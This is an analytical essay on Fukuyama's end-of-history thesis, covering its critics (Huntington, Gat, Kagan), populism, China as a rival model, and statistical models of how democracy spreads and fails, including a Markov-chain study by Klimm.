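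Fukuyama's reply is fair, since an idea can be true whoever thought of it. But the argument then needs its own evidence, and there isn't much. Fukuyama says in a note that the first battle was meant to describe, in some sense, an actual moment in history. His main support is that many aristocracies descended from warriors who had conquered settled farmers. That may explain where some ruling classes came from, but it hardly shows that the slaves' desire for recognition caused everything that followed.

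### From dignity to the vote

Fukuyama thought a liberal democracy recognises its citizens by giving them all the same rights, rich or poor. The vote matters because it gives everyone who must obey the laws a share in making them, so each citizen is to a small extent a master. Recognition is mutual, since the state grants the rights and the citizens agree to obey its laws.

Fukuyama admits that Locke would have approved of nearly all the same institutions, but the two differ on why people value them. Locke saw rights as protecting life and property, while Fukuyama thinks people also want them as a sign of their standing. He pointed out that when Black Americans and women won the vote, people saw it as a symbol of equal worth and not only as a way to protect economic interests. Supporters of civil rights laws regularly said the laws were meant to recognise the dignity of Black people.

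The demand for recognition let Fukuyama complete his earlier argument from education. He argued that schooling makes people more aware of how little their rulers respect them. It also breaks down old class barriers, so people are already used to treating one another as equals when the law comes to require it. He still called the choice of democracy "autonomous", so his claim is only that education tends to lead to democracy.

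### Nation, religion and leader

 

People who want recognition may want it for their nation or their god, and liberal rights may not satisfy them. Fukuyama agreed that nationalism and religion draw their power from thymos. He also thought that conflicts over dignity can be deadlier than those over money, because the parties can divide money but not dignity.

Fukuyama argued that recognition based on nationality is irrational because the differences between peoples are accidents of history, unlike the real difference between human beings and animals. He also argued that a nation that conquers its neighbours ends up like Hegel's master, honoured by people it looks down on.

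This shows that nations cannot all be superior at once, but not that people will stop wanting theirs to be. The comparison with the master is also weak, because the master is alone, while the members of a nation can honour one another as equals and still despise foreigners. Fukuyama himself cites Machiavelli's observation that popular participation made Athens and Rome more aggressive. His argument about Stalin's crowds explains why forced applause might disappoint a dictator, but it leaves out people who cheer willingly, who may feel that the leader respects them more than any parliament does.

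Fukuyama thought that liberal democracy needed these loyalties. He wrote that citizens have to love their democracy partly because it is theirs, and that a country needs a sense of national unity before its democracy can be stable. An independent Lithuania, for example, could be fully liberal if it protected the rights of its Russian minority. So the desire for recognition can support democracy or undermine it, depending on whom people are willing to count as equals. Fukuyama makes a good case that equal rights are the fairest way to settle competing demands for recognition, but his case that people will therefore choose them is much weaker.

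### The last man

Even people who have equal rights may not be satisfied with them. Fukuyama considered a complaint from the left, that capitalism leaves the poor invisible to their fellow citizens, but he thought the complaint from the right was more serious. Friedrich Nietzsche had argued that democracy was simply the victory of the slave, and that its typical citizen was the "last man", who cares about his health and comfort, takes no great risks and feels no shame about living this way. Fukuyama recalled Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member, and asked how much recognition can be worth if everyone gets it for being human.

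Fukuyama didn't share Nietzsche's hatred of democracy, but he agreed that a society without megalothymia would have little art, poor government and second-rate technology. He therefore thought democracies needed safe outlets for ambition. Business was the most important, and he thought it made democracies more stable by keeping restless people out of politics and the army. For those who went into politics anyway, the American Constitution set limits, so a politician who dreamed of being Caesar could become no more than a Jimmy Carter or a Ronald Reagan.

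In the last chapter, Fukuyama doubted that people could exhaust their idealism by becoming "a developer like Donald Trump", a mountaineer or a president. If an earlier generation has already won the just cause, he wrote, people will fight against the just cause: "They will struggle for the sake of struggle." His examples included the French students who rebelled in 1968, though they lived in one of the freest and richest countries in the world and had no clear idea of a better one. A graver example was August 1914, when crowds in Berlin, Paris and London welcomed the war. One German law student on his way to the front called war stupid and unworthy of human beings, but decided that what mattered was being ready to make a sacrifice, whatever it was for.

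Boredom can't fully explain the outbreak of war in 1914, and Fukuyama also lists the alliances, the military planning and the reckless leaders. But he concluded more generally that no form of government satisfies everyone, and that the dissatisfaction he had in mind appears where democracy has triumphed most completely. Despite his title, he wrote that those who feel it "will always have the potential to restart history".

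### Why he did not expect a lasting reversal

Fukuyama rejected the possibility that history would swing for ever between comfortable last men and violent first men. He thought modern war had lost its appeal because it no longer marked out the brave and instead brought mass, anonymous death. Nuclear weapons would make war worse. He also relied on the Mechanism. A country that devoted itself to glory would have to break with the modern economy, and Germany and Japan had learned that trade made them more secure than conquest did. He thought young Americans applying to law school were in far more danger of becoming last men than first men. Finally, he thought liberal democracy gave more scope to desire, reason and thymos together than any known alternative.

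The Mechanism gives a country good reason to avoid ruinous wars but much less reason to stay democratic, since Fukuyama had already argued that modern industry works well under authoritarian governments. Voters tired of liberal democracy could elect a leader who weakens the courts and the press but leaves the economy alone, and the Mechanism would do little to stop them.

Fukuyama ended the book cautiously. He compared humanity to a long wagon train in which some wagons get lost or stop but most eventually reach the same town. He called the evidence about where the wagons were heading "provisionally inconclusive", and said that even if most arrived, the passengers might look around and decide to travel on.

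### Populism as a struggle for recognition

Fukuyama applied the theory to contemporary politics in *Identity* (2018), arguing that demands for dignity drive both left-wing identity politics and right-wing nationalism. He returned to it in his memoir, *In the Realm of the Last Man* (2026). According to Quillette, he describes the problems of today's democracies as ones "of extraordinary affluence" rather than of poverty or serious injustice, and blames much of their turmoil on the urge to struggle for its own sake. Dalmia (2026) introduces an interview with him, *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*, by summarising his view that much of today's politics, from Trump's MAGA movement to the German far right, is a struggle for recognition.

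Prospect reports that Fukuyama feels vindicated by the rise of populism, and he has some reason to. In 1992 he wrote that people might turn against democracy in rich, free and peaceful countries, and that the greater danger would come from the desire for superiority. His theory can explain why fairly comfortable voters are furious about being looked down on, and why a politician who offers them respect may do better than one who offers them money. A purely economic theory would predict that this anger rises when incomes fall and fades when they recover.

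Fukuyama uses the desire for recognition to explain both why people overthrew dictators in 1989 and why they later voted for strongmen. His theory can therefore fit either contentment or rebellion, depending on whether he says equal recognition has satisfied citizens. He also gives two easily confused explanations of populism, that voters are bored and want a grievance, or that they already have one because they feel despised. Together, these explanations could cover almost any voter. Quillette stretches the boredom explanation further by applying it to Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, although neither grew up in a liberal democracy.

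Reviewers of the memoir have raised related doubts. Prospect's interviewer remarked that a history that keeps returning to illiberal government has not ended in any ordinary sense. Byrnes (2026), in *Francis Fukuyama's Failures of Imagination*, complains that Fukuyama sees the flaws in the liberal system but can't take seriously the kind of politics that might repair them. A critic quoted on Book Marks' page for *In the Realm of the Last Man* asks whether anything can reconcile liberal equality with the desire for supremacy, and finds no answer in the book.

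The recognition theory is better at describing what angry voters want than at predicting when voters will become angry or how many will. It would be easier to test if Fukuyama said in advance which groups should rebel. He came close in Prospect, where he illustrated his cyclical view with young Poles, who have never lived under a dictatorship and can imagine that the European Union is one. If he is right, Poles who remember communism should be less drawn to illiberal parties than young Poles are, other things being equal. This can be checked with surveys.

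Donald Trump is a hard case for Fukuyama's account of ambition. In 1992, Fukuyama hoped that business would absorb people who wanted to be recognised as superior, and he cited Trump, then a property developer, as an example. Fukuyama opens his memoir by accusing President Trump of "trying to turn the United States into an authoritarian country", according to Prospect.

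## The claim that liberal democracy has no serious rival left

Citizens who feel bored or slighted under liberal democracy can riot or elect a strongman, but to replace the system they need a form of government they think is better. Fukuyama argued in 1989 that they no longer had one. He wrote of the "total exhaustion of viable systematic alternatives" and gave a reason to dismiss each of liberalism's rivals in turn.

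Fukuyama saw no need to answer "every crackpot messiah around the world", only challengers with important political forces behind them. He never listed his conditions for a serious rival, but they are fairly clear from the cases he accepted and rejected. A rival has to be a systematic doctrine about how to organise a society. A major state or movement has to hold it and claim that it offers a higher form of society than liberal democracy, not just a local arrangement. By this test, Pinochet's Chile was a dictatorship but not a rival, because Pinochet had no doctrine to offer other countries.

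### Fascism, communism, religion and nation

Fascists believed that liberal societies were weak, materialistic and lonely, and that a strong state could cure this by forging the nation into a single people. In Fukuyama's view, the Second World War destroyed their idea along with their governments. He thought people abandoned fascism because it failed, not because it morally revolted them, since plenty had been willing to support it while it looked like the wave of the future. Its doctrine of endless conflict had led to the ruins of Berlin and Hiroshima, and he thought that imitators such as the Peronists in Argentina had withered after the war. The Peronists were a poor example, because their candidate, Carlos Menem, won the presidency in 1989, although he then governed as a free-marketeer.

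Communism was a harder case, because Marx had identified a specific defect in liberal society, the conflict between capital and labour. Fukuyama replied that the West had resolved this conflict. He admitted that the gap between rich and poor Americans had grown, but he blamed the history and culture of particular groups rather than the country's laws, which he considered fundamentally egalitarian. As evidence, he cited shrinking communist parties and conservative election victories from Britain to Japan. But voters who desert the communists may still think that capitalism treats them unfairly. Their votes show that they no longer see communism as the remedy, which is enough to rule it out as a rival but not to show that the West had resolved the conflict.

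The financial crisis of 2008 tested this claim better than anything that had happened by 1989. Mueller (2014), in *Did History End?*, compared the crisis with the 1930s and found that this time people proposed to tinker with capitalism, not to abandon it. An essay in the magazine *The Point* reaches a similar conclusion about the left, quoting Yanis Varoufakis, finance minister in Greece's radical Syriza government. He said that the left was not ready to replace a collapsing European capitalism with "a functioning socialist system" and would have to rescue capitalism instead.

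Fukuyama conceded more to religion. He wrote of an "emptiness at the core of liberalism" and thought religious revivals might be a response to it. But he doubted that politics could fill the gap, and noted that liberalism had arisen because religious societies could not agree on the good life or keep the peace. In his view, only Islam offered a religious state as an alternative. Kramer (2026), in *Fukuyama's End of History*, points out that Fukuyama thought Islam systematic, coherent and potentially universal, unlike most of the remaining alternatives. Fukuyama dismissed it because its political appeal was limited to the Muslim world, where liberal ideas kept attracting people.

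After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many critics thought Fukuyama had dismissed Islamism too quickly. In his 2006 afterword, he answered that jihadists had taken their ideas about the state, revolution and violence from European fascism and communism, not from any genuine Islamic tradition. He also thought them less dangerous than the communists, who had had worldwide appeal and a powerful state behind them. Where Islamists had come to power, as in Iran, Afghanistan and Sudan, their economic and social record gave others little reason to copy them. This answer has held up, as no country without a Muslim majority has since adopted an Islamic government.

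Fukuyama wrote that most nationalists want independence from some other people and have no programme for the economy or society, so a nationalist can also be a liberal. Mueller argues that the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s did not refute this, because small bands of criminals, some recruited from prisons by political leaders, committed much of the violence. The regular army largely fell apart, and soldiers deserted in large numbers, saying they did not know why they were fighting. If he is right, few Yugoslavs saw nationalism as a doctrine worth dying for.

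### What elimination can prove

The argument works only if the list of rivals is complete, and Fukuyama admitted that he could not rule out new ones. Hegel could have argued the same way in 1806, and his list would have included neither communism nor fascism. Both later governed large parts of the world before they failed. According to the essay in The Point, the thesis has to be "correct forever", so each further decade without a rival adds a little support without ever establishing it.

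Fukuyama also applied his test more strictly to some candidates than to others. He dismissed political Islam because it appeals only to Muslims. Yet he counted fascism as a major challenge even though German fascism was meant for Germans, explaining in a footnote that other countries could copy the doctrine's structure. By that looser standard, even a thoroughly nationalist dictatorship would count as a rival if other countries could copy it.

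A dictatorship can also survive without any doctrine. In 1992 Fukuyama compared legitimacy to a cash reserve. Every government fails at something, and one that people believe in can draw on this reserve until things improve. He expected the strongmen who might replace the communists in parts of Eastern Europe to run out of legitimacy eventually, as Latin America's generals had. The comparison is useful, but oil revenue or a loyal police force can also get a government through a bad decade.

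Egypt's current ruler took power without offering a rival principle of government. Mueller thought it might be relevant that the officers who overthrew the country's elected government in 2013 felt obliged to promise new elections. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who had led the coup, won the 2014 presidential election with an official 97 percent of the vote. His rule doesn't contradict Fukuyama's claim about ideas, but it didn't give Egyptians a democracy either. The absence of a competing theory is therefore not enough to justify the expectation that liberal democracy will spread.

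### Huntington's two critiques

Samuel Huntington, who had taught Fukuyama at Harvard, replied in the next issue of *The National Interest* with *The Errors of Endism* (1989). He agreed that communism had lost its appeal but thought it rash to assume that it was "out for all time".

His best objection was that defeated ideas come back. From the 1940s to the 1960s, most economists believed in planning and the welfare state, and classical free-market economics had few defenders. By the 1980s it was dominant again. Social scientists after the war had also expected economic development to do away with religion and nationalism, and it had not. Economic liberalism had therefore won through the kind of revival that Fukuyama thought was impossible for its rivals. His later remarks strengthen the objection. He told Prospect in 2026 that generations with no memory of dictatorship are tempted to experiment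 with it. If he is right, an idea's failure counts against it only while people remember that failure.

Huntington also gave a reason to expect new ideologies, while Fukuyama had only conceded that they were possible. Huntington argued that people invent doctrines to justify what they have and to get more of it. Communism had justified the power of intellectuals and bureaucrats, and he expected them to invent another ideology to replace it. He was less convincing when he warned that believers in the same ideology can fight over it, as Catholics and Protestants did in Europe. Fukuyama could accept this without giving up his claim, because European kings also fought many wars without questioning the divine right of kings.

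Huntington thought the mistake would be harmful because wrongly predicting victory encourages people to relax, while wrongly predicting decline at least encourages them to prevent it. Hoping for a benign end of history was human, he wrote, but "to plan on it happening is disastrous". He noted that Russia had crushed uprisings in Poland and Hungary long before it was communist, and that China might start to expand only once it had industrialised. Garfinkle (2019), in *Huntington’s “Errors of Endism” at Thirty*, calls Huntington's essay prophetic, and it was certainly better on Russia than Fukuyama's. But Huntington's record was mixed. Mueller recalls that in 1984 Huntington had essentially concluded that democracy could spread only through very substantial economic growth or by force, and it then spread through Latin America during a debt crisis.

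Garfinkle also argues that a political order may wear itself out even without a rival. This is the argument, or his guess at it, that Huntington told him had mostly disappeared in editing. Plato thought that democrats come to want so much freedom that they stop respecting the law, and Alexis de Tocqueville thought that the more equal people are, the more the remaining inequalities bother them. Garfinkle concludes that no set of political ideals can last forever. He may well be right, but we can't tell from so general a claim when liberal democracy would fail or what would follow it.

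Huntington (1993) went further in *The Clash of Civilizations?*, arguing that culture would replace ideology as the main source of conflict. In the book that followed, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that countries with similar cultures were coming together and those with different cultures were moving apart. This challenges Fukuyama's test for a rival. If liberal democracy is the product of one culture and cannot take root in others, it is no more universal than Islam, and a rival could stop it spreading without having worldwide appeal.

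Fukuyama replied in 2006 that democracy did grow out of the Christian belief in universal human dignity, but that ideas can spread beyond the culture that produced them, as the scientific method did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the benefits of science become clear much faster than those of democracy. A country loses wars if it lacks modern weapons, but Fukuyama himself had argued that its economy may grow faster without elections.

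Fukuyama's case is stronger when he points to actual countries. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and India are democracies without Christian majorities. Indonesia, the most populous Muslim country, became a democracy after 1997. Fukuyama also cited the political scientist Alfred Stepan, who found that Arab countries, rather than Muslim countries in general, were the real exception to the democratic trend. So the strong version of Huntington's claim is false, although culture may still make democracy harder to establish in some places. Fukuyama still held his view in November 2026, when he told the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias that democracy was born in the West but has a universal meaning and appeal.

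### Why the fascist powers lost

Fukuyama had said that fascism lost its appeal because it lost the war. Azar Gat, who teaches national security at Tel Aviv University, asked why it lost. In *The Return of Authoritarian Great Powers*, Gat (2007) rejected most of the usual explanations. He argued that democracies do not reliably stick together; Britain, for example, had sought an alliance with Germany at the end of the nineteenth century. Fascist governments inspired at least as much popular enthusiasm as democratic ones. Germany was slow to mobilise its economy between 1940 and 1942, but then caught up with the democracies and even surpassed them in the share of output it devoted to the war.

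In Gat's view, Germany and Japan lost because they were medium-sized countries facing a coalition that included the United States. Throughout the twentieth century, American power exceeded that of the next two strongest states combined. Liberal government helped America grow by attracting immigrants, but so did a vast, fertile and thinly populated continent. Without the United States, Gat thought, liberal democracy might well have lost the century's great struggles. He did not apply this argument to communism, because the Soviet Union and China together were large enough to win but were held back by central planning. He therefore agreed with Fukuyama that communism had been eliminated as a rival, and disputed only that authoritarian capitalism had been.

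Gat thought the peacetime evidence was misleading too. Since 1945 capitalist dictatorships have tended to become democratic once they grew rich enough, but these were small and middle-sized countries with no powerful allies available except the United States and its friends. American influence may explain their democratisation just as well as domestic changes do, and China is large enough to resist that influence.

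One can object that Germany made its own enemies, as any government that attacks its neighbours will. Fukuyama meant roughly this when he wrote that postwar opinion saw fascism as bound to destroy itself. The objection is a good defence of his view of Nazi Germany, but it does not apply to a capitalist dictatorship that would rather trade than conquer. Gat thought that China and Russia might create a "Second World" of that sort, nationalist in outlook but part of the global economy. He allowed that China might still democratise, and expected it to take a long time before anyone could tell whether a large country can run an advanced economy without becoming a democracy.

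### China as a model

Whether China is a rival in Fukuyama's sense depends on what its leaders believe and whether anyone else shares those beliefs. In 1992 Fukuyama thought that China after Tiananmen had become just another Asian authoritarian state with no coherent ideology. The American foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan (2008) disagreed, arguing in *Ideology's Rude Return* that Chinese and Russian leaders had not become mere pragmatists when they stopped believing in communism. He wrote that they "believe in autocracy", valuing strong central government and despising the weakness of democracies.

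A government that believes in autocracy at home does not necessarily promote it abroad, and China's official statements are mixed on whether it does so. In October 2017 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China offered a new option to countries that wanted to develop quickly and stay independent. That December he told a meeting of foreign political parties that China would not export its model. In 2021 his government published a white paper describing China's system as a democracy, which its leaders would have less reason to do if they thought they had found a better principle.

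Fukuyama took China more seriously as it grew richer. In 2012 he called it the "single most serious challenge to liberal democracy", according to Dawn's *Competitive decline of great powers seems imminent, says Fukuyama* (2024). By 2024 he thought giving so much power to one leader had exposed weaknesses, and he was not convinced the model could last. These judgements concern how well China is governed, and they could change again if its economy or leadership did.

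They also do not show whether people elsewhere want to live under one-party rule. Loans, trade agreements and votes at the United Nations are poor evidence on this, since a government can want a Chinese-built railway without wanting to adopt China's political system. Polls that ask whether people like China are poor evidence too, because someone may admire its factories, or be annoyed with the United States, and still expect to vote at the next election.

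### From "More Proof" to "no better alternative"

In October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fukuyama published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "More Proof That This Really Is the End of History". *Not at the End of History quite yet* (Braverman, 2022) quotes its opening argument that the past year had revealed weaknesses at the core of Russia and China, strong states that had claimed they could act decisively while democracies dithered. Fukuyama argued that concentrating power in one leader "all but guarantees low-quality decision making", and that support for a leader can disappear at any moment where the public has no part in politics.

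The economist Brad DeLong (2022), in *Yes, History Goes Barrelling Along*, remarked that nobody who was really at the end of history would feel the need to write an essay like Fukuyama's. The American Conservative complained that the stifled culture and worthless work Fukuyama expected without liberal democracy already existed under it.

A larger difficulty is that Fukuyama had changed his argument. In 1989 he said that the remaining dictatorships had no doctrine that outsiders could believe in, and in 2022 he emphasised that they governed badly. Bad government is easier to observe, but democracies make terrible decisions too, as Fukuyama recognised when he broke with his political allies over the American invasion of Iraq. He would need to show that democracies make fewer such mistakes or correct them sooner. That is plausible, since voters can remove the people responsible, but one bad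 year for Russia and China is weak evidence for it, and the Chinese Communist Party was still in power four years later.

By November 2026 the worst news for Fukuyama's thesis came from the United States. In an interview, *End of History Doesn't Mean Civil Rights Gains Can't Be Lost* (Dalmia, 2026), he argued that Trump was "repatrimonializing" the state, turning an impartial administration back into one that serves the ruler's family and friends. In the second part of the interview, eight days later, he still saw no better alternative to liberal democracy. He said he worried about pessimism becoming "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because people who do not believe that democracy is the future will not vote or support its institutions.

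Huntington had worried that optimism about democracy would make people complacent, while Fukuyama now worries that pessimists will give up on it. Both could be right about different people. But if democracy survives only where enough citizens believe in it, no historical force guarantees its survival, and predicting its revival is partly a way of encouraging people to bring it about.

The New Republic's *Francis Fukuyama Was Right About Liberal Democracy* argues that such setbacks support his thesis, because liberal democracy has faltered through its own failings while no serious competitor has captured people's imagination. That seems accurate, but it also shows that the lack of a competitor does little to protect liberal democracy. A ruler can give offices to his relatives without a theory of history or converts abroad. The essay in The Point drew on Fukuyama's later books about the origins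 of the state to suggest that liberal democracy might end in "a slow slide back into what came before" rather than in the victory of a new ideology.

### What would count against the claim

The test Fukuyama offered in 1989, a return to Brezhnev's system, is too narrow because a new rival need not be communist. A clearer counterexample would be a large, successful state whose leaders openly taught that government without competitive elections is better in principle, for other countries as well as their own, and who won converts abroad. Converts in free countries would be the strongest evidence, because nobody forces them. Mao's China had such converts among students in Paris. If a party in France or India campaigned to abolish competitive elections on the Chinese model and won millions of votes, that would seriously weaken Fukuyama's claim. Most populist parties are not counterexamples, because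 they say they are giving power back to the voters.

The claim would also be weaker if China became as rich as Western Europe and stayed that way for a generation with no elections and no great demand for them. That would remove Fukuyama's reason for calling China's system unsustainable. It would not show that anyone else wanted the system, but by Fukuyama's own account of fascism, many people will support whatever looks like the wave of the future. Researchers could detect such support early by surveying people in democracies on whether they would give up competitive elections for a government like China's.

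## Counting democracies and projecting the trend

Besides arguing that liberal democracy had outlasted its rivals, Fukuyama counted the countries that had adopted it. His 1992 book contains a table of liberal democracies in eight selected years, with these totals:

| 1790 | 1848 | 1900 | 1919 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 25 | 13 | 36 | 30 | 61 |

Fukuyama saw a "pronounced secular trend in a democratic direction" in these figures, using "secular" to mean long-term. The total fell twice, and he asked why the 1930s or the 1970s should not come back. He answered that the earlier declines had eventually been reversed. He compared them to business cycles, and thought that even the failure of democracy across a whole region would not count against the trend.

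The comparison is fair up to a point, but economists have far more evidence than eight totals for saying that economies grow in the long run. There is also no known limit to how rich a country can become, whereas the share of countries that are democracies cannot exceed 100 percent and may stop rising long before that. Fukuyama's figures can't show where the rise in the number of democracies would level off.

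### What the table counts

Fukuyama adapted the table from one that the political scientist Michael Doyle published in 1983. Doyle counted countries that had a market economy, representative government, external sovereignty and legal rights, and he left out those with fewer than a million people. His criteria are looser than the definition Fukuyama gives a few pages earlier, which requires universal and equal adult suffrage. No country had that in 1790 or 1848, the table's first two years. The United States and Switzerland appear in all eight columns, although slavery was legal in much of the United States in both those years and Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. The number of democracies would rise more steeply under Fukuyama's own definition, but the trend would cover barely a century.

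The 1990 total of sixty-one democracies is also generous. Fukuyama says in a note that Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classed ten of them as only "partly free", including Mexico, Singapore and Turkey. He adds that Thailand had since stopped being a democracy. East and West Germany have separate rows, so Germany counts twice in 1990, and also in 1919, thirty years before the two states existed. Removing these cases leaves forty-nine democracies in 1990, still well above the thirty-six of 1960, though a stricter count would lower the earlier totals too.

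More seriously, the table omits the number of countries in the world, which roughly doubled between the end of the First World War and 1990 as empires broke up. In *The Third Wave* (1991), Huntington calculated the share of countries that were democratic, also leaving out the smallest ones. The share was about 45 percent in both 1922 and 1990, so by this measure democracy had only returned to its earlier peak. The low points had risen a little, from about a fifth of countries in 1942 to about a quarter in 1973.

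The table does support Fukuyama's point about reverses in one respect. Of the sixty-two countries it lists as democracies in at least one of the eight years, all except Lebanon were democracies in 1990. Chile, Greece, Czechoslovakia and many others had lost democracy and regained it.

### Waves without an end point

Huntington divided much the same history into waves. He defined a wave of democratization as a period in which many more countries become democratic than cease to be. The first wave ran from 1828, when the United States was extending the vote to most white men, to 1926. A reverse wave from 1922 to 1942 began with Mussolini's seizure of power in Italy. The second wave ran from 1943 to 1962 and owed much to the Allied victory and the end of colonial rule. A second reverse wave, from 1958 to 1975, included military coups across Latin America and elsewhere. The third wave began in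 April 1974, when Portuguese officers overthrew their country's dictatorship. The dates overlap because some countries were becoming democratic while others were abandoning democracy.

Huntington mostly explained the third wave by causes particular to its time. Dictatorships had lost wars or mismanaged their economies. After the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, the Catholic Church began to oppose authoritarian governments, which it had often supported. The European Community, the United States and eventually Gorbachev's Soviet Union pressured dictators or stopped protecting them, and each success encouraged people in neighbouring countries. Economic growth had also helped. Several of these causes could operate only once, such as Moscow's abandonment of its allies in Eastern Europe.

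On Huntington's view, nothing guarantees that each wave will reach further than the last, or that the waves will ever stop. He thought a third reverse wave was quite possible. Although he and Fukuyama disagreed about whether history was heading toward an endpoint, both expected the number of democracies to rise during a wave, so the figures up to 1990 fit both accounts equally well.

### How often democracies begin and fail

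A simple model makes the difference clearer. Suppose that every year a fraction p of the non-democracies become democratic and a fraction q of the democracies fail. If a share x of countries are democracies this year, the share next year will be x(1 − q) + (1 − x)p. The share stops changing when the number of new democracies equals the number that fail, so (1 − x)p = xq, or x = p/(p + q).

In a hypothetical world of 180 countries, 54, or 30 percent, are democracies. Each year, a country that is not a democracy has a 2 percent chance (p) of becoming one, and a democracy has a 1 percent chance (q) of ceasing to be one. In the first year, on average, about 2.5 countries become democratic and 0.5 stop being so. The share of democracies rises to about 48 percent after 23 years and 58 percent after 46. It is approaching two-thirds, because 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. When there are 120 democracies and 60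 other countries, an average of 1.2 countries a year move in each direction, so the total tends to stay the same. Someone who had seen only the first half century, with its steady progress and occasional failures, might reasonably expect the rise to continue until every country was a democracy.

More frequent transitions to democracy raise this long-run share, but they can't bring it to 100 percent while democracies continue to fail. With p at 10 percent and q at 1 percent, the long-run share is 91 percent. With p at 2 percent and q at only 0.1 percent, so that the average democracy lasts a thousand years, it is 95 percent. If the rates are constant, every country ends up democratic only if q is zero, which makes democracy what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that countries never leave once they enter it. If the rates can change, the share could also approach 100 percent, provided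 that q shrinks towards zero as democracies grow older and p does not shrink as well.

Fukuyama's claims differ in how much of this they require. In 1992 he asked whether history would lead "the greater part of humanity" to liberal democracy. If we count countries instead of people, that requires only that p be larger than q. The "universalization" of liberal democracy he described in 1989 requires q to fall to zero. His theory of recognition suggests that q should be low, since citizens who have equal rights should want to keep them. But his discussion of bored citizens suggests that q would stay above zero, and he expected some new democracies to relapse.

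The published counts give rough values of p and q. At most one of the thirty democracies in Fukuyama's 1975 column had dropped out by 1990, so q was at most about 0.2 percent a year. Of roughly a hundred other countries, about thirty-one became democracies in those fifteen years, so p was about 2.5 percent a year. At those rates, at least 92 percent of countries would eventually be democratic.

Rates from the last twenty years produce a very different projection. According to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), 76 of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free, so about 0.67 percent of them lost that rating each year. Nine countries rose from Partly Free to Free and kept the higher rating, and Bhutan rose from Not Free to Free. Those ten were among roughly a hundred countries not rated Free in 2005, so 0.53 percent of that group rose each year. If these rates continued,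 the share of countries rated Free would settle at about 44 percent. The actual share in 2025 was 45 percent.

These estimates are crude because comparing two dates misses any country that changed and changed back in between, and because Freedom House's "Free" is a stricter standard than Doyle's. But the gap between 92 and 44 percent is too large for differing definitions alone to explain. Projecting the 1975–1990 rates forward gives something close to Fukuyama's universal democracy, while projecting the rates since 2005 gives no further progress at all. Neither period is obviously the normal one. The two rates also vary with a country's income, which a model with one p and one q for all countries ignores.

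### Modelski and Perry's curve

In *Democratization in Long Perspective* (1991), George Modelski and Gardner Perry made one of the first formal projections of democracy's spread. They treated democracy as an innovation that spreads through the world's population, much as a new technology does. Adoption of an innovation often follows an S-shaped logistic curve. It is slow at first, fastest when about half the population has adopted the innovation, and slower again as fewer people are left to adopt it. They fitted such a curve to the share of people living in democracies since the nineteenth century. The fitted curve reaches 90 percent, their mark for near-saturation, early in the twenty-second century.

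This forecast includes a date, which Fukuyama never offered. But in its standard form the curve can only rise, because the ceiling is 100 percent and there is no term for democracies that fail, so q is zero from the start. The data determine only how fast the world becomes democratic, since the model already assumes that it will.

So far, the share of people living in democracies is well below the forecast. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) estimate that 50 percent of the world's people lived in democracies in 2005. A logistic curve that passed through that point and reached 90 percent around 2110 would have been at about 60 percent in 2025. The actual figure was 26 percent. India accounts for much of the shortfall, because it has about 18 percent of the world's people and the report now classifies it as an autocracy. Population shares are sensitive to a few very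 large countries. If China became a democracy, the figure would rise by nearly as much as India's reclassification lowered it.

### Klimm's twenty-one states

Florian Klimm, a researcher in computational biology, made the most direct attempt to quantify Fukuyama's thesis in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022). He used a more detailed version of the model with p and q. A Markov chain is a process in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present state. Klimm used twenty-one states, the scores from −10 to +10 in the Polity dataset, which rates governments on how openly they choose their leaders, how far they limit those leaders' power and how freely people can take part in politics. He called countries at +10 full democracies.

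Klimm took yearly scores for 193 countries between 1800 and 2018, counted how often countries moved from each score to every other, and turned the counts into probabilities. Most governments stay as they are from one year to the next. A country at −10 has a 97.5 percent chance of staying there the next year. Countries in the middle of the scale are the least stable, and a country at 0 has only a 78 percent chance of keeping its score.

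He then calculated the distribution that these probabilities would eventually produce, and treated it as a mathematical version of the end of history. In this distribution, 46 percent of countries are full democracies, 26 percent are partial democracies and 28 percent are autocracies. Individual countries would still move between these categories, but the share in each would stay the same. The paper's conclusion gives 49 percent for full democracies and 26 percent for autocracies, which does not match its abstract or its results.

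In the projection, which starts from 2018, the share of autocracies rises until 2063, when it peaks at 34 percent, and then declines. It rises at first because the world had many partial democracies in 2018, and in the short run these are more likely to become autocracies than full democracies. The world takes about four hundred years to come within one percentage point of the final distribution. Klimm also simulated 100,000 governments of each kind. Half of the full democracies became autocracies within 244 years, while half of the full autocracies crossed to the democratic side of the scale within 69 years.

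Klimm agrees with Fukuyama that full democracy is the most durable form of government, but he found "no statistical evidence" that it would become universal. His method weakens the second finding. Some changes never occurred in the data, such as a jump from −10 to −1, and Klimm did not want to call them impossible, so he added 1/21 to the count of every possible change before calculating the probabilities. This standard technique guarantees that the chain settles into a single long-run distribution. But it also gives every full democracy some chance of failing each year, so full democracy could not be an absorbing state, one that countries never leave, whatever the data showed.

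The added amounts have a small effect on the result. When Klimm repeated the calculation without them in a supplement, the share of full democracies rose by only about 2.5 percentage points. If no country had ever left the top score of +10, the share would have risen much more, because countries would have kept arriving there. The small rise means that countries have fallen from +10, and these falls, more than the statistical technique, keep the share below 100 percent.

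Klimm also makes a slip in illustrating the method with three kinds of government. In his example, an autocracy has a 70 percent chance each year of staying one, a 20 percent chance of becoming mixed and a 10 percent chance of becoming a democracy. A mixed government has a 40 percent chance of becoming an autocracy, a 50 percent chance of staying mixed and a 10 percent chance of becoming a democracy. A democracy has a 90 percent chance of surviving and a 10 percent chance of becoming mixed. He incorrectly gives the long-run shares as 5/16 autocracies, 3/16 mixed governments and 8/16 democracies.

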